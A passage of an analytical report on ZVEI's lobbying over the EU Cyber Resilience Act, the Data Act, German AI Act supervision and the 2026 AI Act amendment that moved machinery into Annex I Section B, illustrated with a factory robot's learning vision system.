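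Its other demands resemble those on the AI Act. In June 2025 ZVEI asked for at least 36 months between the citation of the relevant standards and the end of the transition period, a year more than it wanted for AI, and again proposed Module A as a stopgap. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), the European digital industry association, also wants the dates to depend on the citation of standards. On reporting, ZVEI would let companies use one platform for incidents under both the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS 2, the EU directive on the cybersecurity of important organisations. It would also drop the early warning that manufacturers must send within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, leaving only the fuller report due within 72 hours. A single platform would not weaken security, but without the early warning authorities could lose two days in which they might have alerted others.

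ZVEI's most distinctive proposal is an exemption for "benign products", meaning products too limited technically to cause a cybersecurity risk. It is based on a recital in the directive on electromagnetic compatibility, which leaves out equipment that cannot cause interference. ZVEI (2026) estimated in March that about 60,000 models, 75 percent of one product portfolio, could qualify as non-critical. ZVEI wants the exemption because, according to its *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), every unit sold from December 2027 must comply, even if the model has been on the market for years, and redesigning or documenting an old chip may not be worth the cost.

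The examples show that the line is hard to draw. A passive electronic component is plainly harmless, but ZVEI's 2025 list also included barcode readers. Many of these act as a keyboard for the connected computer, so a manipulated barcode can enter commands.

### The Data Act

The other worst case of 2024 was the Data Act, which gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate and lets them share it with other companies. ZVEI argued that this "access by design" contradicts the "privacy by design" of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its example was an office coffee machine used by several people. The manufacturer may not give one person's data to another without a legal basis, but can hardly separate the records. ZVEI also saw a conflict with NIS 2, because an attacker can learn from operating data how a plant works.

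At first ZVEI asked mainly for clarification and looser data protection rules. By June 2025 it wanted to repeal the Data Act's sharing duties in chapters II and III, for consumers as well as businesses, and to keep compulsory sharing only where studies had shown a market failure. In February, ZVEI (2026) repeated this demand regarding business data and asked for better protection of trade secrets. In parallel, ZVEI (2026) made recommendations on the Commission's Digital Fitness Check, a wider review of digital law, which it called a final opportunity to correct the Data Act, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act.

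A manufacturer that must give valuable machine data to a competitor whenever a customer asks may design products that record less, which would also leave less data for industrial AI. But a factory that cannot obtain the data from its own machines may have to pay whatever the manufacturer charges for maintenance, and a voluntary system lets the manufacturer decide whether to share that data.

ZVEI accepts this reasoning for cars and cites Commission studies showing that carmakers' control of vehicle data restricts competition. Some of its members supply carmakers and would benefit from access to that data. For machinery, where its members more often hold the data, it expects others to prove the failure first.

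In June 2026 ZVEI's managing director and the head of DIGITALEUROPE took the trade-secret argument further in *Too fast and too short-sighted*, writing that companies must share data even when it contains trade secrets and that this largely undermines intellectual property (Bäumchen and Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026). They left out the Data Act's safeguards, which allow protective measures and, where serious economic damage is highly likely, refusal to share the data. ZVEI had described this mechanism a year earlier and complained, more accurately, that its threshold was impractically high.

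### Supervision in Germany

The AI Act leaves enforcement largely to the member states. In Germany, the federal states (Länder) carry out much of the market surveillance of products. In May 2024 ZVEI warned against repeating the experience of the GDPR, which the data protection commissioners of the Länder had interpreted in different ways. It wanted a central office, possibly the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which already regulated telecommunications and energy networks. The office would work with the existing product authorities, serve as the single contact for companies, and be able to settle disputes between authorities with a uniform interpretation.

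The German government's 2025 draft law made the Federal Network Agency the general supervisor and left AI in already regulated products to the authorities that supervised those products. In October ZVEI welcomed this "hybrid" model, which spares a machine builder from dealing with one authority for the machine and another for its software. ZVEI also supported a coordination centre at the agency, but doubted that the many sectoral authorities would have enough trained staff in time.

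The Bundesrat, which represents the Länder, objected to the division of work. In March 2026 it asked to delete the paragraph on product authorities and give those cases to the Federal Network Agency as well, according to the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026). That would have spared the Länder a new task and put more AI expertise in one place, but manufacturers would have had two supervisors. The Bundestag kept the paragraph. It was due to vote on the law on 11 June, when Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026) welcomed the clarity about responsibilities. The Bundesrat dealt with the law on 10 July.

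The law, known as KI-MIG, took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the EU's deadline for naming the authorities. The authorities for the product laws in Annex I, Section A also supervise AI connected with those products (*Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). The same principle applies to the authorities that authorise notified bodies. The Federal Network Agency supervises most other AI systems, with exceptions such as finance and the media. It is also directly responsible for AI in radio equipment (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026), so some ZVEI members will deal with it anyway.

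ZVEI got the structure it had supported, but a weaker coordination centre than it had wanted in 2024. The centre advises other authorities on complex decisions when they ask, and works towards uniform answers to legal questions that affect several sectors. The law does not let it impose an interpretation on a product authority.

ZVEI had also asked for legally binding guidance and for conformity assessments in the regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment) that other companies could rely on. The agency offers a sandbox and an advice service, mainly for smaller firms. No German authority could fully meet the demand for binding guidance because, as ZVEI acknowledged, only the European Court of Justice can give binding interpretations of the AI Act.

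## Machinery and the 2026 amendment of the AI Act

The later deadlines gave manufacturers more time but did not address ZVEI's oldest complaint, double regulation. A mobile robot that carries parts around a factory can serve as an example. Its vision system, trained on images to recognise people, stops the robot when someone comes near. After delivery, the system keeps learning from what its cameras record.

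### The robot's duties under two laws

Under the 2024 text of the AI Act, this vision system is high-risk. It performs a safety function, and the Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving behaviour from machine learning. The manufacturer would therefore have had to comply with both laws.

The Machinery Regulation already has some rules for such machines. TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of German testing companies, lists them in *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026). The table compares these rules with the AI Act's requirements.

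| Subject | Machinery Regulation | AI Act, 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Consider the risks that arise as the robot's behaviour evolves | Run a risk management system throughout the AI system's life |
| Records | Record safety-related decisions | Log events automatically |
| Control | Keep the robot within set limits and allow corrections | Enable people to oversee and stop the system |
| Reliability | Prevent uncontrolled changes while the robot learns | Ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
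| Training data | No AI-specific rule | Use relevant and representative data |
| After sale | No AI-specific plan or reporting duty | Monitor the system and report serious incidents |

The AI Act and machinery law overlap considerably on risks, records, control and reliability. One log and one well-made risk assessment could probably serve both. The AI Act's rules on training data and monitoring add new work, but they matter for safety. If a robot's training images show only people standing upright in good light, it may fail to recognise a worker kneeling behind a pallet. Machinery law obliges the manufacturer to prevent a resulting accident, but it has no rules on choosing the images.

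### Two definitions of a safety component

Under the 2024 AI Act, a part is a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure would be dangerous. The Machinery Regulation's definition is narrower. VDMA, Germany's mechanical engineering association, quotes one of the regulation's extra conditions, which is that the product must be able to function without the part or with a normal component in its place.

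If the robot also steers with its vision system, and no ordinary part could replace that system, the system is a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation. ZVEI complained in June 2025 that a single risk assessment could lead to both classifications for the same product.

The conflict makes little difference to this robot, because the Machinery Regulation separately lists machines with built-in safety systems that learn and requires a notified body for those too. It matters more for software that has no safety function, such as a program that plans the robot's route. If a planning error could send the robot into a worker, the program is a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation, so the manufacturer has to apply two legal tests to the same software.

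ZVEI had similar complaints about other products. In July 2024 the Commission drafted an explanation of how the AI Act fits with the Radio Equipment Directive, but almost a year later it had still not finished it. ZVEI said the draft would have greatly, though unintentionally, increased the number of high-risk systems. A draft Commission FAQ on medical devices had about 40 questions, and ZVEI said even these did not cover every open point. One of the conflicts it named was that the AI Act aims to minimise risk, while medical device law weighs risk against benefit.

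### From exemption to a move within Annex I

In June 2025 ZVEI proposed exempting Section A products from the AI Act and adding AI requirements to the sectoral laws where necessary. These requirements should not go beyond those of the Act. ZVEI's second choice was to move all of Section A into Section B. In response to the Apply AI strategy, it urged the EU to use the planned Digital Omnibus to exclude industrial AI from the Act.

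The Commission's proposal of November 2025 offered later deadlines and some simpler procedures but left Section A unchanged. Guerzoni (2025) wrote in *EU Digital Package Falls Short for EU’s Tech Manufacturers*, a statement for Orgalim, that the changes were nowhere near the simplification manufacturers needed. In December, however, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B, which gave industry a useful precedent.

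Parliament went much further, adopting a position on 26 March 2026 that would have moved every Section A law. The Council was more cautious. Its presidency proposed a narrower definition of safety component, guidelines on combining procedures, and a way to waive individual AI Act requirements where sectoral law had similar ones.

On 30 April, during the final negotiations, ZVEI published *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus*, a Q&A defending Parliament's position. A few days later, ZVEI's *Industrial AI in the AI Omnibus* (2026) criticised the Council's position as inadequate. ZVEI still preferred Parliament's approach but would have accepted a Council variant known as "Option D". By then it was asking for much less than a full exemption.

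### One assessment or two?

In the Q&A, ZVEI says that manufacturers must carry out two separate conformity assessments for one product. This is wrong, because Article 43(3) makes the AI check part of the sectoral assessment and Article 8(2) allows combined testing and documentation. The robot would have needed one procedure and one CE mark.

Later in the same document, ZVEI acknowledges these provisions and makes a better argument. It says the AI Act's duties still apply in full even where the sectoral law already has comparable ones. It adds that many notified bodies lack authorisation under the AI Act, so manufacturers often cannot use the combined procedure, and it repeats its complaint about missing standards.

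Moving the requirements to another law does not solve the shortages of notified bodies and standards. Someone still has to write standards for AI in machinery and train people to examine it. The duplicated content is a stronger argument for the move. The robot's manufacturer would have had to work out which parts of the AI Act its existing risk assessment already covered, and the Commission had issued no guidelines on this.

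In a recital to the 2026 amendment, the EU legislature rejects the charge of duplication, describing the AI Act's requirements as a complement to product law because they deal with risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. This is only partly true for the robot, since the Machinery Regulation also has rules on how a learning machine may change. The argument is much more convincing for a lift or a gas appliance, because the laws on those products do not mention AI. ZVEI's case is therefore strongest for machinery and considerably weaker for Section A as a whole.

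### The cost figures

ZVEI puts the additional compliance costs at up to €319,000 for a single high-risk product, or between €23,850 and €40,400 if the company can reuse existing systems. It attributes both estimates to the Commission but does not name the source document. Its discussion of costs links only to a written Commission answer to a parliamentary question, which it cites for the burden on small firms. ZVEI also estimates, without giving a source, that the current system would cost €30 billion over five years.

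For many of ZVEI's members, the lower range is probably more realistic. ZVEI itself argues that industrial manufacturers already manage risk and quality under product law, so they should be able to reuse those systems. It expects true costs to exceed the Commission's estimates but offers no calculation. Elsewhere in the Q&A, it gives the Commission's "optimistic" estimate as more than €40,000, even though €40,000 is the top of the range.

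The €30 billion is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Reaching it would take about 94,000 high-risk products at €319,000 each, or more than 740,000 at €40,400. Fewer products would be needed if the total included recurring annual costs, but ZVEI does not say whether it counts such costs or how many products it assumes.

A more basic problem is that the per-product figures are for complying with the AI Act, and only part of that work duplicates other law. ZVEI insists that the requirements would still apply after the move to sectoral law. If so, manufacturers would still have to pay for most of them. The same objection applies to DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), which claims that the machinery deal saves a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in the first year.

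ZVEI is right, however, that fixed costs add more to the cost of each industrial product, because companies sell fewer of them. A cost of €40,400 adds €404 to each robot if the manufacturer sells 100, but about 40 cents to a household robot that sells 100,000 units.

### The critics of the move

On 11 March 2026, nine organisations opposed the move in an open letter, *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung* (2026). They argued that legislators would have to develop AI requirements again in many separate laws, with different standards, timetables and test procedures, and that there was no guarantee legislators would do so. They also argued that companies would face more bureaucracy. They preferred clear guidelines on how the AI Act and the sectoral laws fit together.

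TÜV AI.Lab, which also signed the letter, examined the twelve areas of product law in Section A. It found no AI-specific requirements in eleven of them and only partial ones for machinery. It predicted that new sectoral rules would apply in the early to mid-2030s at the earliest, which would leave a gap of five to ten years. It also pointed out that Parliament's text did not oblige anyone to write those rules.

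The testing companies have a commercial interest here because they sell conformity assessments, and TÜV-Verband and DEKRA, from the same industry, also signed the letter. But so did AlgorithmWatch and The Future Society, which campaign on AI policy, and anyone can check the finding about the eleven areas against the laws. TÜV AI.Lab exaggerates, however, when it infers "complete deregulation" of AI in these sectors. Specific rules on matters such as training data and human oversight would have disappeared, but a law that never mentions AI still requires a safe product.

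In reply, ZVEI said that only the legal route would change and that the Commission could add the requirements by delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law. It also argued that the Section B approach was already working for cars and aircraft. That claim is premature because, according to a recital of the 2026 amendment, the Section B laws will incorporate the AI requirements "in due course", so there is little experience to judge the approach by. ZVEI had a better example in marine equipment, which follows the NLF but was already in Section B. This undermines the objection that Section B was never meant for NLF products.

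ZVEI also said the move would make self-assessment possible again. That would mean less outside scrutiny for some products, which is hard to reconcile with ZVEI's assurance that the level of protection would stay the same.

KAN, which looks after workers' interests and whose members include employers as well as unions, took a position on the omnibus without discussing machinery's place in Annex I. Its *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung im Hinblick auf die Vereinfachung der Umsetzung* (2026) called for the Act to keep strict requirements, so that AI systems are safe by design, without depending on instructions to staff. KAN also opposed the longer delay for AI in products. It argued that the manufacturers of these products had been able to prepare since 2024, and wanted the rules to apply to them at the same time as to the Annex III uses.

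In its *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Gewerkschaftsbundes zu den Entwürfen der EU-Kommission* (2026), Germany's trade union federation, the DGB, rejected wider exceptions for mid-sized companies or whole sectors and warned that each new exception hollows out the law. This objection loses much of its force if the requirements move into machinery law in full, but in March 2026 it was still uncertain whether they would.

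### Disagreements among the allies

ZVEI counted 48 trade associations that supported merging Sections A and B, though they differed on which outcomes they would accept.

The BDI, like ZVEI, wanted to merge the two sections. In its position paper, Khubbeeva and Pühl (2026) added the condition that sectoral rules must not go beyond the AI Act. Without this limit, a robot manufacturer could escape the Act and then face stricter AI rules under machinery law. They also asked to delay all high-risk requirements by 24 months, with a fixed date, because up to 35 standards were still to come and companies need at least a year to apply even one.

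VDMA was less willing to compromise than ZVEI, which was prepared to accept "Option D". In a paper it sent to members of the Bundestag on 22 April, according to the Lobbyregister (2026), VDMA demanded that at least the Machinery Regulation move to Section B. If legislators could not agree on a substantial simplification, it preferred to keep the original provisions, because a halfway solution might cause even more confusion.

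VDMA also opposed adding wording on new health and safety requirements for AI because it considered the Machinery Regulation's own provisions sufficient. ZVEI meanwhile assured critics that all of the AI Act's requirements would remain. Both associations wanted machinery in Section B, but VDMA's version would have applied fewer specific requirements to the robot.

### What the amendment changed

Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 6 to 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The final law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moves the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B. All other Section A laws stay there, so medical devices and radio equipment remain directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

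In response to the warning about a regulatory gap, the legislators required the Commission to adopt delegated acts that add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028, the same day as the AI Act's rules for other products. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its provisions on quality management, stored logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Their level of protection must also be consistent with the AI Act. This is much closer to what ZVEI had described than to what VDMA wanted.

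Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend this period by another two. To allow for the full four months, the Commission should adopt the act by the beginning of April 2028, and manufacturers will need the text well before then. If machinery-specific standards are not ready, manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards to show that they meet the new requirements.

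The amendment also changes the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A part now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, performance optimisation or quality control does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This should settle many of the cases ZVEI had complained about since 2021, such as software that looks for scratches on finished parts. Legislators did not adopt VDMA's proposal to add the Machinery Regulation's extra condition, so the two laws still define the term differently.

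Products that stayed in Section A got some relief. A third-party assessment no longer makes an AI safety component high-risk if the law requires the assessment solely for reasons other than health and safety, such as the use of radio spectrum. ZVEI had raised this problem for radio equipment in 2021. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where sectoral law already gives equal protection, so that the matching AI Act duties can be limited. The effect may be modest, because most of these laws have no AI-specific rules to compare with the Act's.

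Bitkom (2026) welcomed the deal as a good signal for industrial AI but wanted the same solution for medical devices and radio equipment. DIGITALEUROPE called it a major win for manufacturers and a missed opportunity for medical technology. According to Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026), consumer advocates feared a lower level of protection. ZVEI does not appear to have published a reaction. In its Lobbyregister entry on 5 June, it still demanded the full exemption.

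### The robot after the amendment

From 20 January 2027, the robot's manufacturer must comply with the Machinery Regulation and use a notified body. The AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to the vision system, but the Machinery Regulation should contain its own versions of them by August 2028. The manufacturer will then have to check its training images, monitor the robot after sale and report serious incidents, as the 2024 text of the AI Act would have required.

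The manufacturer no longer has to compare two sets of requirements, which is a real benefit but saves only a fraction of the total cost. Article 6(1) of the AI Act still determines whether the vision system is high-risk, using that Act's definition of a safety component. The manufacturer also still needs a notified body to assess the robot, because the Machinery Regulation requires one for this kind of learning system. If the Commission misses its deadline, the robot will be subject only to the Machinery Regulation's existing rules, which contain nothing specific on training data.

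A small design change, freezing the vision system after training and before the robot is sold, could matter more than the amendment. In TÜV AI.Lab's reading, the Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving behaviour do not cover a frozen system, although the robot must still meet the general rules for autonomous mobile machines. If no other provision requires a notified body, the vision system is not high-risk under Article 6(1), and the planned delegated acts will not cover it either. A frozen system can overlook a kneeling worker as easily as one that keeps learning, and TÜV AI.Lab considers frozen systems especially important in practice.
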